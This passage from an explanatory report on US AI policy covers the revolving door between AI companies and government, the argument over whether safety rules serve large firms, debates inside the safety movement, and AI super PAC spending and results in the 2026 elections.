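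Experts often move between companies, charities and governments, so the same person may help write a rule, enforce it and later work for a company that must follow it.

- Dean Ball criticised compute thresholds as a policy analyst, worked at the White House, and then became OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He signed *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing down.
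- Paul Christiano moved from OpenAI to the federal testing centre, while the centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025.
- Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, which has funded many AI safety organisations, and also joined Anthropic in 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

These moves give agencies and charities people who know how frontier models work. Former employees can also tell advocates which safety practices a company follows and which it has abandoned. That may be why OpenAI's lawyers asked Calvin for his messages with former employees. But an official who hopes for a job at a company has a reason not to offend it, and an advocate may have the same reason.

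The removal of Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, from the testing centre suggests that a background in the industry can also be a liability. Staff who leave a company can also become its most damaging critics. Gizmodo linked the signing of the two California bills to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI companies might be causing a catastrophe.

### Do safety rules serve the large companies?

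In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays to explain why some regulations have unlikely supporters. Baptists backed the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this model to AI in 2023, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers.

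David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar charge in October 2025. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him as accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means that an industry or company gets regulators to serve its interests. Sacks blamed Anthropic for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. According to The Decoder, Amodei replied that SB 53 was written to affect only companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

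The charge depends on whether a law costs the large companies' competitors more than it costs the large companies. Suppose writing a framework, updating it every year and sending the required summaries costs $5 million a year. This figure is invented, but the reasoning applies to any fixed cost.

| Company | Annual revenue | Extra cost under California's heavier duties | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
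| Start-up with a frontier model | $100 million | None | 0% |
| Company just past the revenue threshold | $600 million | $5 million | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, at its reported rate in summer 2026 | $65 billion | $5 million | less than 0.01% |

The start-up has only the lighter duties, so SB 53 does little to keep small competitors out of the market. A successful challenger that has just passed $500 million in revenue bears the largest relative cost, but that cost is less than 1 percent of its revenue and is unlikely to stop it from growing.

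The charge is stronger against some other rules. The EU's AI Act has no revenue test, so a small company that spends about $10 million on a 10^25 FLOP training run has the same duties for that model as Google has for its own. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act's low revenue test would cover well-funded challengers before they had many customers.

Exemptions based on compute also weaken as more models cross the threshold, because some fairly small developers will lose them. A revenue test still protects those developers from the heavier duties, but not from the lighter ones.

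Most large companies also did not behave as the model predicts, which counts against the charge. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly support SB 53. If the law had favored incumbents, more of them should have supported it. It could still have benefited Anthropic in particular, because the company had already paid for many of the required practices and its competitors would have to pay for them too.

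Anthropic's position on distillation is better evidence of self-interest. Willison reports that in July 2026 the company did not sign an open letter supporting models with openly available weights. It said it had never called for a ban on such models but wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Distillation lets weaker developers catch up cheaply, so stopping it would protect Anthropic's business. It could also keep dangerous capabilities from developers with poor safeguards, and both motives may be real.

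By August 2026 the argument had moved on to stricter rules. Sacks warned that a federal agency would become "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and would leave models waiting for approval while Chinese developers went ahead. This is a reasonable objection to licensing, but none of the state laws requires a licence. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies with a comparison to restaurants: large chains comply with food safety rules more easily than small ones do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules.

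A joint slowdown might breach competition law if the leading companies agreed among themselves how quickly to release models, as one of the OpenAI signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledged. Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable way" to cooperate. An agreement could preserve the leaders' advantage if it bound every company, but it would let others catch up if it bound only the leaders.

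### Does company support win better laws?

Supporters of these alliances can point to the two California bills. Anthropic supported SB 1047 hesitantly. Amodei told Newsom he was not certain the bill's benefits outweighed its costs, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had fully endorsed.

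Anthropic's support may have helped SB 53 pass, but comparing two bills can't establish how much it mattered. SB 53 also imposed lighter duties and followed the recommendations of Newsom's own expert group. Most of the industry therefore had less reason to fight it, and it might have passed without Anthropic's support.

Companies can also give legislators technical evidence that advocates lack. When an opponent says that a duty is impossible to carry out, a developer that already carries it out can rebut the claim. Anthropic did this for SB 53 by pointing to its published safety policy and model reports. A reader of thezvi who sometimes speaks to policymakers makes a related point about *Pacing the Frontier*. He writes that officials know they can't judge the technology themselves, so a public statement from people who build it helps them justify acting. This is one person's impression, but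 it fits how California legislators have used expert reports and company endorsements.

The same evidence is awkward for advocates, because a law that mostly requires what frontier developers already do changes little about how they behave today. Its main value is in making it harder for them to stop later. That could matter, because in February 2026 Anthropic itself weakened an earlier promise to pause.

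### Does it soften the demands?

Groups that want a halt judge the movement more harshly. They think a movement that needs company support will ask only for what companies can accept. Nate Soares of MIRI criticized *Pacing the Frontier* clause by clause, in comments that thezvi reprints. He welcomed the statement but called it "softpedaling". He disliked its opening about AI's potential to improve the world and thought "pace" was a weak word for stopping. He thought the signatories should have said that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control.

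The newsletter's author agreed with Soares about the danger, but thought that many people would not have signed the statement if it had included the word "stop". They disagree about what such a statement is for. A weaker text can show officials that concern is widespread, but a stronger one would give them a more accurate picture of what the most worried signatories believe.

SB 53 offers some evidence that safety advocates have softened their demands. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and kept companies' risk assessments of internal models out of the public reports. Encode and the Secure AI Project remained sponsors. KQED headlined its story *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. But the sponsors also had to satisfy a governor who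 had vetoed a stricter bill, so the amendments don't show that the sponsors gave way to please Anthropic.

Companies also tend to endorse bills that are already weak, so a link between company support and weak laws doesn't by itself show that the support weakened them. Clearer evidence of influence would be a group dropping a demand after accepting a company's money, or keeping quiet about its donor's misconduct. Events since Anthropic's first gift are slight evidence against such influence. Carson's ARI rejected the June draft of the federal bill even though it included safety rules, and Anthropic itself moved from advocating transparency towards advocating a government power to block models.

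None of this rules out a less visible effect. Organisations may choose their campaigns with future donors in mind, and staff may avoid proposals that would embarrass former colleagues. A company also risks little by supporting a strict federal law that is unlikely to pass. A better test would be whether Anthropic still supported such a law when Congress was about to apply it to one of Anthropic's models.

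#### Do the radicals help the moderates?

Even if moderate groups ask for too little, groups such as MIRI and PauseAI might make it easier for them to succeed. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested it in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, and the second group was more radical in some versions of the text than in others.

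Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderate group's description stayed the same, but participants saw the group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

That last result matters for AI because the groups that want a halt are radical mainly in their demands. PauseAI relies on lawful protest, and MIRI writes books and draft treaties. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that these groups' demands alone make Encode or ARI more popular. The experiments don't justify more extreme tactics either, since earlier ones by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest actions can reduce public support for a movement.

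The experiments also measured what members of the public thought shortly after reading a description, so they can't show how a governor decides whether to sign a bill, or whether a more popular moderate group gets a stricter law. In AI policy, the companies compete for the moderate position too. Next to a group that wants all frontier training to stop, both ARI and a company that offers only to publish its safety framework may look reasonable. To find out which benefits, researchers would have to include a company among the groups participants compare.

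## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 US elections?

Most candidates backed by AI money won in 2026, but there is little evidence that the money decided many races. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation, backed 48 candidates for Congress, and at least 41 won. Its rival Public First, which wants stricter rules, backed 17, and 10 won. NDTV Profit published both counts when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Many of Leading the Future's winners ran in seats their party was almost certain to hold. Both networks spent little on the close contests that settled who controls Congress.

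### Two networks and their accounts

Leading the Future started in August 2025. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Public First followed a few months later. Its co-founder Brad Carson said in a Bloomberg article republished by the Los Angeles Times that his side had to respond once Leading the Future tried to repeat the crypto industry's tactics from 2024.

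The two networks disagree less than their fight suggests. Both support some safeguards, such as protecting children online, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. A central dispute is whether a federal law should override state laws (UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light rules and one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
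| Arms for each party | Think Big (Democrats), American Mission (Republicans) | Jobs and Democracy (Democrats), Defending Our Values (Republicans) |
| Total spending reported | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Direct spending in congressional primaries | $27 million | About $23 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 to 43 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The reported totals are much larger than the direct spending on candidates in Federal Election Commission (FEC) records. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent a combined $50.7 million in the primaries. Leading the Future accounted for about $27 million, which leaves about $23 million for Public First, little more than a third of the total it claims. Leading the Future spent about $10 million more on the general election, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election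 bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The remaining money includes over $2 million that Leading the Future spent on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, and $3 million that Public First gave to a committee supporting Scott Wiener. Staff and issue advertising may account for more of it. The best figure for direct spending on congressional races is probably from the tracker Tech Influence Watch, which counted $79 million by all AI super PACs across 68 seats.

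Early fundraising claims also exceeded recorded receipts. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reported that Leading the Future said it had raised more than $125 million in 2025. The main committee's filing with the FEC (2026) shows $50.3 million received by the end of that year. The larger figure presumably included pledges.

Either way, others spent more on the election. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, spent $166 million. The congressional figures also leave out state races, for which Meta had announced $65 million. All the American laws with compute thresholds are state laws, so Meta's money may affect them more than its size suggests.

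### The fight over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, a safe seat in Manhattan. He campaigned for mandatory reporting, independent safety tests of frontier models and possibly a "kill switch". Leading the Future's early advertisements instead attacked him for his past work for Palantir, a technology company with contracts with the immigration authorities. Bores replied that he had left the company because of its work for those authorities.

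More than $40 million in outside money made Alex Bores's House primary the most expensive of the cycle. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* is the source for most of the largest known amounts.

| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.1 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For his opponent Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |
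| Public First's Democratic arm | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement | For Bores | $2.5 million |

Several news reports put Public First's share at $15 million. A lower figure fits the federal records better, because Sledge found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, and $8.1 million of that was against him, which leaves $13.2 million. Transformer reports that all the AI safety super PACs supporting him spent more than $19 million in total.

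Bores lost to Lasher by about 35 percent to 39. The result doesn't look like a victory for the industry's money once Bloomberg's is counted, because about $18 million helped Lasher and about $19 million helped Bores. Lasher also had endorsements from the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, who had been his mentor, and from Governor Kathy Hochul, who had employed him as her policy director.

Bores's position improved after Leading the Future entered the race. The betting market Kalshi put his chance of winning at 10 percent in November 2025 and 31 percent on the day before the vote. He trailed by nine points in an April poll, but the May polls had the candidates within four points of each other. The attacks brought him national press coverage and helped persuade safety groups to spend so much on him. Nobody knows how he would have done if both sides had stayed out.

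The industry didn't gain a reliable ally either. Lasher had promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" involved. The race was also one reason Leading the Future lost the second $25 million that Brockman had planned to give. That sum was three times what the group had spent against Bores.

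### What a win rate leaves out

A super PAC can get a high win rate just by backing favourites. If it backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and 8 who each have an even chance, it should expect about 43 winners before it spends anything, slightly more than Leading the Future had.

Leading the Future often backed favourites. In the spring it supported Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, two Republican front-runners for the Senate whom President Trump had endorsed. Its record of 41 wins out of 48, or 85 percent, matches the rate Fairshake achieved in its larger races of 2024. Pro-Israel groups did better in 2026, when 169 of their 185 candidates won, according to The New Arab's *US midterms 2026* (2026). Public First may have taken on harder races, so its lower rate doesn't show that its money was less effective.

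White's *Election results* examines the primaries for 88 seats in which crypto and AI super PACs spent money. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them, but 28 percent of their dollars went to the losing side.

#### Money in the close races

Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The final share was probably higher, because much of the money for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, came in the last weeks. Leading the Future still finished with just over $20 million unspent. Observers told Sledge that the super PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

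These are the competitive races for which Sataua gives results. The sums cover spending over the whole cycle.

| Race | Candidate and network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican), Leading the Future and an allied group | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican), Public First | $0.27 million | Beat an independent, 50.3% to 43.7% |
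| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), Leading the Future | $0.26 million | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer (Republican), Public First | $0.86 million | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (Republican), Leading the Future | $0.59 million | Lost, about 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (Republican), Leading the Future | Over $0.5 million | Lost, about 46.8% to 50.1% |

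Democrats won every one of these races in which they ran, whichever network opposed them. A national swing explains that better than AI money does, and The New Arab reports that many saw the swing as a response to the war with Iran and rising fuel prices. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, the money may even have hurt Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

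Money has a better chance of changing the result of a primary, where voters can't choose by party. Public First spent more than $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, and she beat a progressive challenger in North Carolina. NDTV Profit describes her win as narrow, but *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that she "sailed" to victory. The money could have been decisive if the race was close, but it probably wasn't if she won easily.

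#### Politicians who weren't on the ballot

Leading the Future may have attacked Bores mainly to warn others. Molly White, who runs Tech Influence Watch, pointed out in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would have little effect on AI law, but other candidates would notice what happened to him. Fairshake had made a similar example of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, when it spent $40 million to help defeat him. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said early in 2026 that politicians in both parties feared a repeat.

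If the warning works, a legislator quietly drops a bill or never writes it, so there is no vote to count. Researchers could look for indirect signs, such as fewer members with difficult primaries ahead sponsoring strict AI bills. The public evidence so far suggests the warning isn't working. Donalds backed state AI rules after Leading the Future had spent $2 million on him. Brown won a Senate race in 2026 while campaigning on voters' unease about data centres. Lori Trahan made her federal bill stricter after the election. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted in a syndicated article on NDTV Profit that members would fear the voters more than the industry's money.

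But deterring a few senators could be enough to block a bill, and they would never have to explain why they decided that AI regulation wasn't worth the trouble.

### What voters objected to

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. More than half also said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. However, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told a *Newsweek* webinar a week after the election that only 1 percent of his respondents named AI as what drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

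Both results can be right, because a voter who cares most about fuel prices can still call data centres a major factor when a pollster asks about them. NBC's result shows that the subject mattered to many people, and Buchanan's shows that it was rarely the main concern. Buchanan's respondents still included AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

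The NBC question also combines AI with data centres, which makes it poor evidence about frontier safety. Data centres were on the ballot themselves, and the side that wanted to limit them won 40 of 41 local measures. In a survey of 1,000 adults in August, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65 percent opposed building them in their own community, including 52 percent of Republicans. The researchers asked people to explain their views in their own words:

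- 28 percent mentioned harm to the environment.
- 15 percent mentioned their quality of life, including noise.
- 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the AI industry.
- 10 percent mentioned the cost of electricity and other utilities.

Some of the 13 percent were worried about safety, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a large scale. But a law that makes developers test models above 10^26 FLOP would do nothing about water use or electricity bills, which concerned more people.

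Fear for jobs was also part of the mood, though these polls don't show how large a part. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said at the same webinar that voters weren't angry about one thing but felt the world was slipping out of their control. A politician could respond with safety tests for frontier models, but also with a moratorium on data centres or help for displaced workers. Safety advocates can fairly say that voters want more regulation, but there is much less evidence that voters want the kind the advocates propose.

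### What changes in Congress

From January, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, so they will decide which bills get hearings and votes. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans there to pass them and at least eleven to override a veto.

Leading the Future's remaining influence is probably greatest here, because it only has to help prevent a 60-vote majority. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said publicly after the election that regulation could not pass without 60 votes. But deadlock would leave state laws in place, and the industry wants Congress to override them. Democrats also took full control of the government in six more states, some of which could pass their own frontier AI laws. Companies that dislike this prospect may accept stricter federal rules in exchange for preemption.

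Two new House members have written AI laws. Scott Wiener knows from SB 1047 and SB 53 which duties companies fought and which they accepted. Manny Rutinel made his support for state AI regulation central to his campaign in Colorado's 8th district. The Colorado law he helped write covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring and used no compute threshold. Both can offer colleagues detailed knowledge of AI legislation, but first-term members seldom control what a committee does.

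House Democrats haven't agreed on who will handle AI. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had left open creating a special panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their authority. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it.

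Democrats can begin investigations without Republican votes or the president's signature. They have signalled they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee could subpoena a developer's records of an incident or of the compute it used for a model, and could ask for the federal testing centre's unpublished findings. The administration might refuse to hand over its documents, but a company would find it harder to ignore a subpoena.
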